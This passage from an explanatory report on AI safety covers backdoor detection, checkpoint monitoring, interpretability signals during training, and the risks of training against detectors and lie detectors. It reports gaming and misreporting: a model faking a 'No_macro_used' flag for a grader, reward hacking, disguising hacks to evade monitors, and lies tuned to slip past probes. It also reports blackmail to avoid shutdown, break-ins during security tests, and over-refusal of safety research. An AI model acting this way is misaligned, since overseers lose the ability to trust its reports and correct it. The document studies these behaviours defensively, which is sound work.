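Two features make the defender's job easier than it might be in practice. First, the defender has to judge only one input, not a whole model, because earlier work had shown that backdoors can be undetectable when the defender has to judge the whole model. Second, the attacker can't choose the trigger. If it could, the original and backdoored functions could exchange roles and no defence would work.

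With unlimited computation, the answer depends on how flexible the class is. The relevant measure is the VC dimension, $d$, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Take the rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is at least $t$". They can give either answer to a single number, but they can't answer 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one, so $d$ is 1. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

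$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Defence is therefore nearly certain to succeed if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. If it isn't, the defender may do no better than tossing a coin.

The defence that achieves this relearns the function. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on a limited number of random inputs and uses them to predict its answer on the input in question. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains no input on which $f^*$ and $f$ disagree, so the prediction reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer, the input is probably the trigger.

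For example, suppose $d$ is 10 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. The proof then uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses with probability at most about 0.00015. If the backdoor affected one input in 100, samples could contain only about 20 inputs, too few for this proof to guarantee anything. For common kinds of neural network, $d$ is typically at least as large as the number of weights. For a network the size of GPT-2 Small, the theorem would therefore guarantee a reliable defence only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 124 million.

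The general prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, so it is impractical for large problems. But some classes are efficiently learnable, which means that a reasonably fast algorithm can, with high probability, use examples to find a function that is almost always right. For those classes, the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions and keep the rest of the defence unchanged. The defence is then efficient too, as long as the backdoor affects few enough inputs. However, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size.

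Sometimes a defender can do much better than relearning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, a random input reaches a particular leaf 30 tests deep about once in a billion times. A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore sends at most about one input in a million to leaves that deep. If a backdoor affects a tiny enough share of inputs, say less than $2^{-60}$, the trigger must reach a leaf at least 30 tests deep in either the original tree or the backdoored one, and it is very unlikely to do so in the original. So the defender only has to run the tree once on the input and count the tests.

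Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function arrived at its answer. They are interested in it because they see backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, which relearning might not remove. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model the first time, training a new model on its answers might produce another. A method that recognised the computation by which a model inferred that it was no longer in training would avoid this problem. They have few examples of such methods, though, and the obvious extension to logical formulas, looking for unusual inputs at each gate, fails on a formula they describe.

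They also note that the theorems rely on the trigger being chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would come from its training data and architecture, and might be exactly the kind that is hardest to notice. But developers have information that the defender in this game lacks, since they have the training data and can save copies of the model during training. Christiano and colleagues think this might be enough to find a trigger that is hidden in the finished model.

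## Watching a training run and acting on what is found

During training, developers regularly save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, so they can resume the run after a hardware failure. They can also use checkpoints to inspect the model before training ends. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first family of models for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training. The assessment revealed several problems, including the models' willingness to take harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

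### Checkpoints and the speed of formation

With a series of checkpoints, developers can compare a model with its earlier self from before a flaw appeared, which they can't do with only the final weights. The checkpoints also show roughly when the flaw appeared, so developers know which training data to examine. If Hubinger is right that a model passes through a stage when it has no reason to hide anything, developers can catch it at that stage only by inspecting checkpoints.

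These advantages depend on how slowly the circuit forms. The circuit for modular addition grew for about 8,000 passes before accuracy jumped, so checkpoints saved every 1,000 passes would have shown it about eight times along the way. For a circuit that takes $T$ steps to form, with a checkpoint every $k$ steps, the chance of catching it half-formed at least once is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{T}{k}\right)$$

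if it is equally likely to start at any point between two checkpoints. A circuit that forms over 200 steps has only a 20% chance of being partly built at a checkpoint if developers save one every 1,000 steps. If it starts at step 5,300, it is absent at step 5,000 and complete at step 6,000. Developers could still find it 500 steps after it formed, which is much better than finding it after the run. But they would have had no early warning, and their detector would have to recognise the finished circuit, including any part that conceals it.

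To see such a circuit at five stages, developers would need to save a checkpoint every 40 steps. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. Over 100,000 steps, the checkpoints would need 5 petabytes of storage, compared with 200 terabytes if they were saved every 1,000 steps. It would be cheaper to wait until a detector flags a change between two checkpoints, then repeat that part of the run with the same data and save more often. This helps only if the detector flags the change and the same circuit forms again in the repeated run.

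More inspections also mean more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless checkpoints and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 checkpoints is 63%. The real figure would probably be lower because neighbouring checkpoints are similar, but a detector that runs throughout training still needs a stricter cutoff than one that runs once.

### A signal that needs no label for danger

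Developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. One of its main tools, the local learning coefficient, estimates how complex the network's current solution is. It corresponds to the $\lambda$ that is weighed against the loss in singular learning theory. Using it doesn't require examples of dangerous models or prior knowledge of a circuit.

Let $w^*$ be the current weights, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ gets small, and leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

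$$V(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

for some constant $C$. Suppose a network has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The weights with a loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, then $w_2$ can take any value in its range, and the region is a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is ½. The second solution is simpler because it needs only one weight to be right.

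Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network. Researchers instead let the weights wander near $w^*$ under a noisy version of training and measure how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L(w)\big] - L(w^*)\Big)$$

With a million training examples ($n$), an average rise of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. Researchers repeat this calculation at each checkpoint and look for where the curve of estimates levels off or changes direction.

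In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues did this for a language model with two layers and about 3 million weights. They used plateaus in the curve to divide its training into five stages. In the first stage, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which, and in the second it learned longer common phrases. It formed previous-token heads in the third and induction heads in the fourth. The loss fell fairly smoothly throughout, so these stages were much harder to see in the loss curve. George Wang and colleagues later estimated the coefficient for individual attention heads and found that heads with different functions followed different curves.

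These were harmless circuits in a very small model, and the researchers needed other tests to identify each stage. The coefficient can show that a network's structure is changing, but its curve could bend the same way whether the model was learning grammar or learning to recognise tests. Because it is a single number for the whole network, it may barely change when a small circuit forms in a large model, and the estimate depends on how the researchers set up the noisy training. Nobody has shown that it can reveal a concerning circuit, but it might help developers decide which checkpoints to examine with more resource-intensive tools.

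### Readings from Claude's training

Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. To find out why, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, on five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the explanations mentioned the right language well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian example, the explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

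The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. Retraining without them would have been a stronger test, but this is still a good example of a detector leading developers from an odd behaviour to its likely cause. The flaw was not hidden, because anyone reading the answers could see that they were in the wrong language.

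The readings from Claude Mythos Preview's training come closer to showing concealment. In one transcript, the task prohibited macros, a kind of reusable shortcut in code. The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Its written output didn't explain why. The autoencoder's explanations described reasoning about a presumed grader and described the variable as a trick to mislead it. A careful reviewer could have noticed the macro and the false statement, but would have had trouble telling a trick from a mistake. The explanations help make that distinction, though they come from a single transcript and a tool that often produces false details.

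Another case shows how such a reading could mislead. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Some explanations mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The explanations also suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and a separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, but did not conclude that it had planned to deceive anyone. A detector that only searched the explanations for deception would have flagged this case.

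### Repairing the data or going back

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company responded to signs of reward hacking in the same model's training. In February 2026, developers noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding many disclaimers to get more of a reward meant to encourage honesty. The developers discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training environments so it wouldn't learn them again.

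Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes everything the model has learned since, including things that no detector noticed. Developers can't easily get the same result by subtracting the harmful updates afterwards, because later training has built on them. But they need to know when the problem began, because if a circuit had started to form before the checkpoint, part of it would remain. They also have to fix whatever caused the problem, or training may build the circuit again.

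In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking or broken tasks, and put those back only after repairing them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Too many false alarms may lead people to ignore real ones in this way.

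Finding the cause can be slow. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a fix for the blackmail behaviour took several months. In a simpler case, a model refused too many requests about AI safety research. Developers traced this to an imbalance between two kinds of safety data, which had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. They corrected the imbalance without training on any AI safety research requests. The update also lists flaws that may have no bad example to remove. A model might generalise wrongly from examples that are each harmless, or a deceptively aligned model might produce only data that looks good.

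Anthropic tries to keep the detector that found a problem out of the process of fixing it. Developers build a small test that recreates the problem and use it to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a source separate from the detector and the test. Developers can then use the original monitors and audits to check the result independently. The separation is incomplete because these monitors still influence which problems developers try to fix. Anthropic acknowledges that repeatedly adjusting training in response to an evaluation can have a similar effect to training on it directly.

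An independent check can also miss a serious problem. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved by attacking only the permitted targets.

### Penalising what a detector flags

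A more direct response is to add the detector's score $D$ to the loss, with a constant $c$ that sets how much it matters:

$$L_{\text{new}} = L + c\,D(h)$$

Training then changes the weights in whatever way lowers this sum. It might remove the dangerous computation, or it might only change the activations $h$ so that the detector gives them a lower score.

The linear probe with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -4$ gave the activations $(3, 1)$ a score of 1. Moving them to $(2.6, 1.2)$ lowers the score to the cutoff at zero. From there, the activations can move any distance along the direction $(1, 2)$ without changing the score. A real network has thousands of activations at each position, and a linear probe responds to only one direction in that space. The network could therefore keep the same information in a form that the probe doesn't detect. Gradient descent can produce this change even if the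 model has no knowledge of the probe and no goal of avoiding it.

Anthropic tested whether its training monitors, which read transcripts, could still detect reward hacks after a model deliberately disguised them. Before any disguise, the monitors caught about 90% of a set of known hacks often enough for each to count as a severe issue. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitors reliably caught. After one attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack was still caught often enough to count as severe. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against these monitors, but a model that was trained against them would get far more than 50 attempts.

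Google observed something similar in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The reasoning used words related to hacking 61% less often, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

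In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the reward, mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the change.

The penalty acted on text, not on circuits. A model can stop writing about a shortcut without changing the computation behind it, and that computation may be harder to hide from a detector that reads activations. The experiment shows how a penalty can make a source of evidence less reliable, but not how quickly this would happen to a probe or an autoencoder.

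Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. A technical error gave the code that assigned rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected office tasks, some science problems, and tasks in which the model used a computer's graphical interface. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the models' reasoning.

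### Training with lie detectors

*Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, studies a less direct use of a detector. It explains that carefully checking a single transcript from a coding agent could cost thousands of dollars, so developers would like to use cheap reviewers for most answers and expensive ones only for those that a lie detector flags. But training could teach a model to tell lies that the detector misses.

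*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this on 65,000 invented conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations. The assistant's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer denies that anything happened. The detector was a linear probe on a Llama model's activations, trained on 5% of the examples. It affected only the labels on the remaining examples and was not part of the reward.

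Simulated reviewers gave the truth a value of 1, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. If the detector catches a fraction $p$ of lies, the average value of a lie is

$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

This is greater than 1 only if $p$ is below one third. A model that doesn't know which lies the detector would catch should therefore tell the truth whenever the detector catches more than a third of them.

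The models did much worse than that when they learned by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model tries several answers to each question and training strengthens the ones that score best. When the detector caught fewer than roughly 70% to 75% of lies, the models lied in more than 85% of their answers. They had evidently learned which lies the detector used in training would miss, and it almost never caught them. But when the detector caught 95% of lies, the resulting model lied only 8% of the time.

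Models were also more honest when they could explore less during training. With DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of answers, they lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave think this is because the model can't try many lies and learn which ones succeed.

The third condition was a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model. In GRPO, training maximises

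$$R - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, the rate of lying fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. When $\beta$ was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At 0.001, every answer began with the same strange formula about "initial reports". Strong penalties may not be practical for the largest models, though, because developers now train reasoning models with lower and lower values of $\beta$.

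Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, training the model on fixed examples, keeping it close to an honest model, and keeping another monitor out of training to check for evasion. These precautions seem sensible, but the evidence comes from one dataset and from models with at most 8 billion parameters that had all already been through honesty training. A more accurate reward model generally led to more lying, which is a bad sign for stronger systems.

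The experiment also provides little evidence about circuits that hide from a detector, because the detector read the original Llama model's activations, not those of the model in training. The trained model could therefore evade the detector only by changing its words. Many of the lies that got through still scored higher than truthful answers, so a stricter cutoff would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

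### Interpretability tools in the training loss

The strongest objection to putting an interpretability tool in the loss is that developers need it more as a source of evidence than as a training signal. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that training against interpretability tools or written reasoning makes models substantially harder to monitor. It adds that selecting against visible reward hacking may favour models that misbehave in ways developers can't see. The damage would also be hard to notice, because a broken detector gives the same result as a working one when there is nothing to find.

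Supporters of further work on the idea reply that a detector can be imperfect as long as gradient descent can't find a way around it. Training moves in small steps, and perhaps for some detectors every step that lowers the detector's score also weakens the dangerous computation. If researchers understood why gradient descent produced a particular update, they could check whether it was removing the computation or hiding it. The results from FAR.AI partly support the view that the outcome depends on the details. But nobody can yet interpret the updates of a large model in this way, so developers would be relying on a condition they couldn't check.

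Penalizing a model when a detector finds deliberate deception might remove the planning but leave habits that have the same effect. For example, a model could learn to phrase its reports in a way that reassures reviewers without ever representing a plan to mislead them. The detector would correctly show no plan, but the reports would be no more reliable.

A weaker alternative is to use the detector only to accept or reject whole training runs. Suppose that 10% of runs produce a concerning circuit, and the detector catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. The share of runs with the circuit then falls from 10% to about 1.2% among those that pass, and gradient descent gets no information from the detector about how to avoid it. But if developers keep changing their training methods until a model passes, they may gradually select methods whose flaws the detector misses, and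 the 90% catch rate would no longer apply.

It seems better to repair the data and return to an earlier checkpoint first, and to penalise a detector's score only if another detector stays out of training. The second detector should preferably use a different signal from the first. Johnston and colleagues found that anomaly detectors based on activations tended to fail on the same tasks, so a model that had learned to evade one probe might well evade another it had never trained against.
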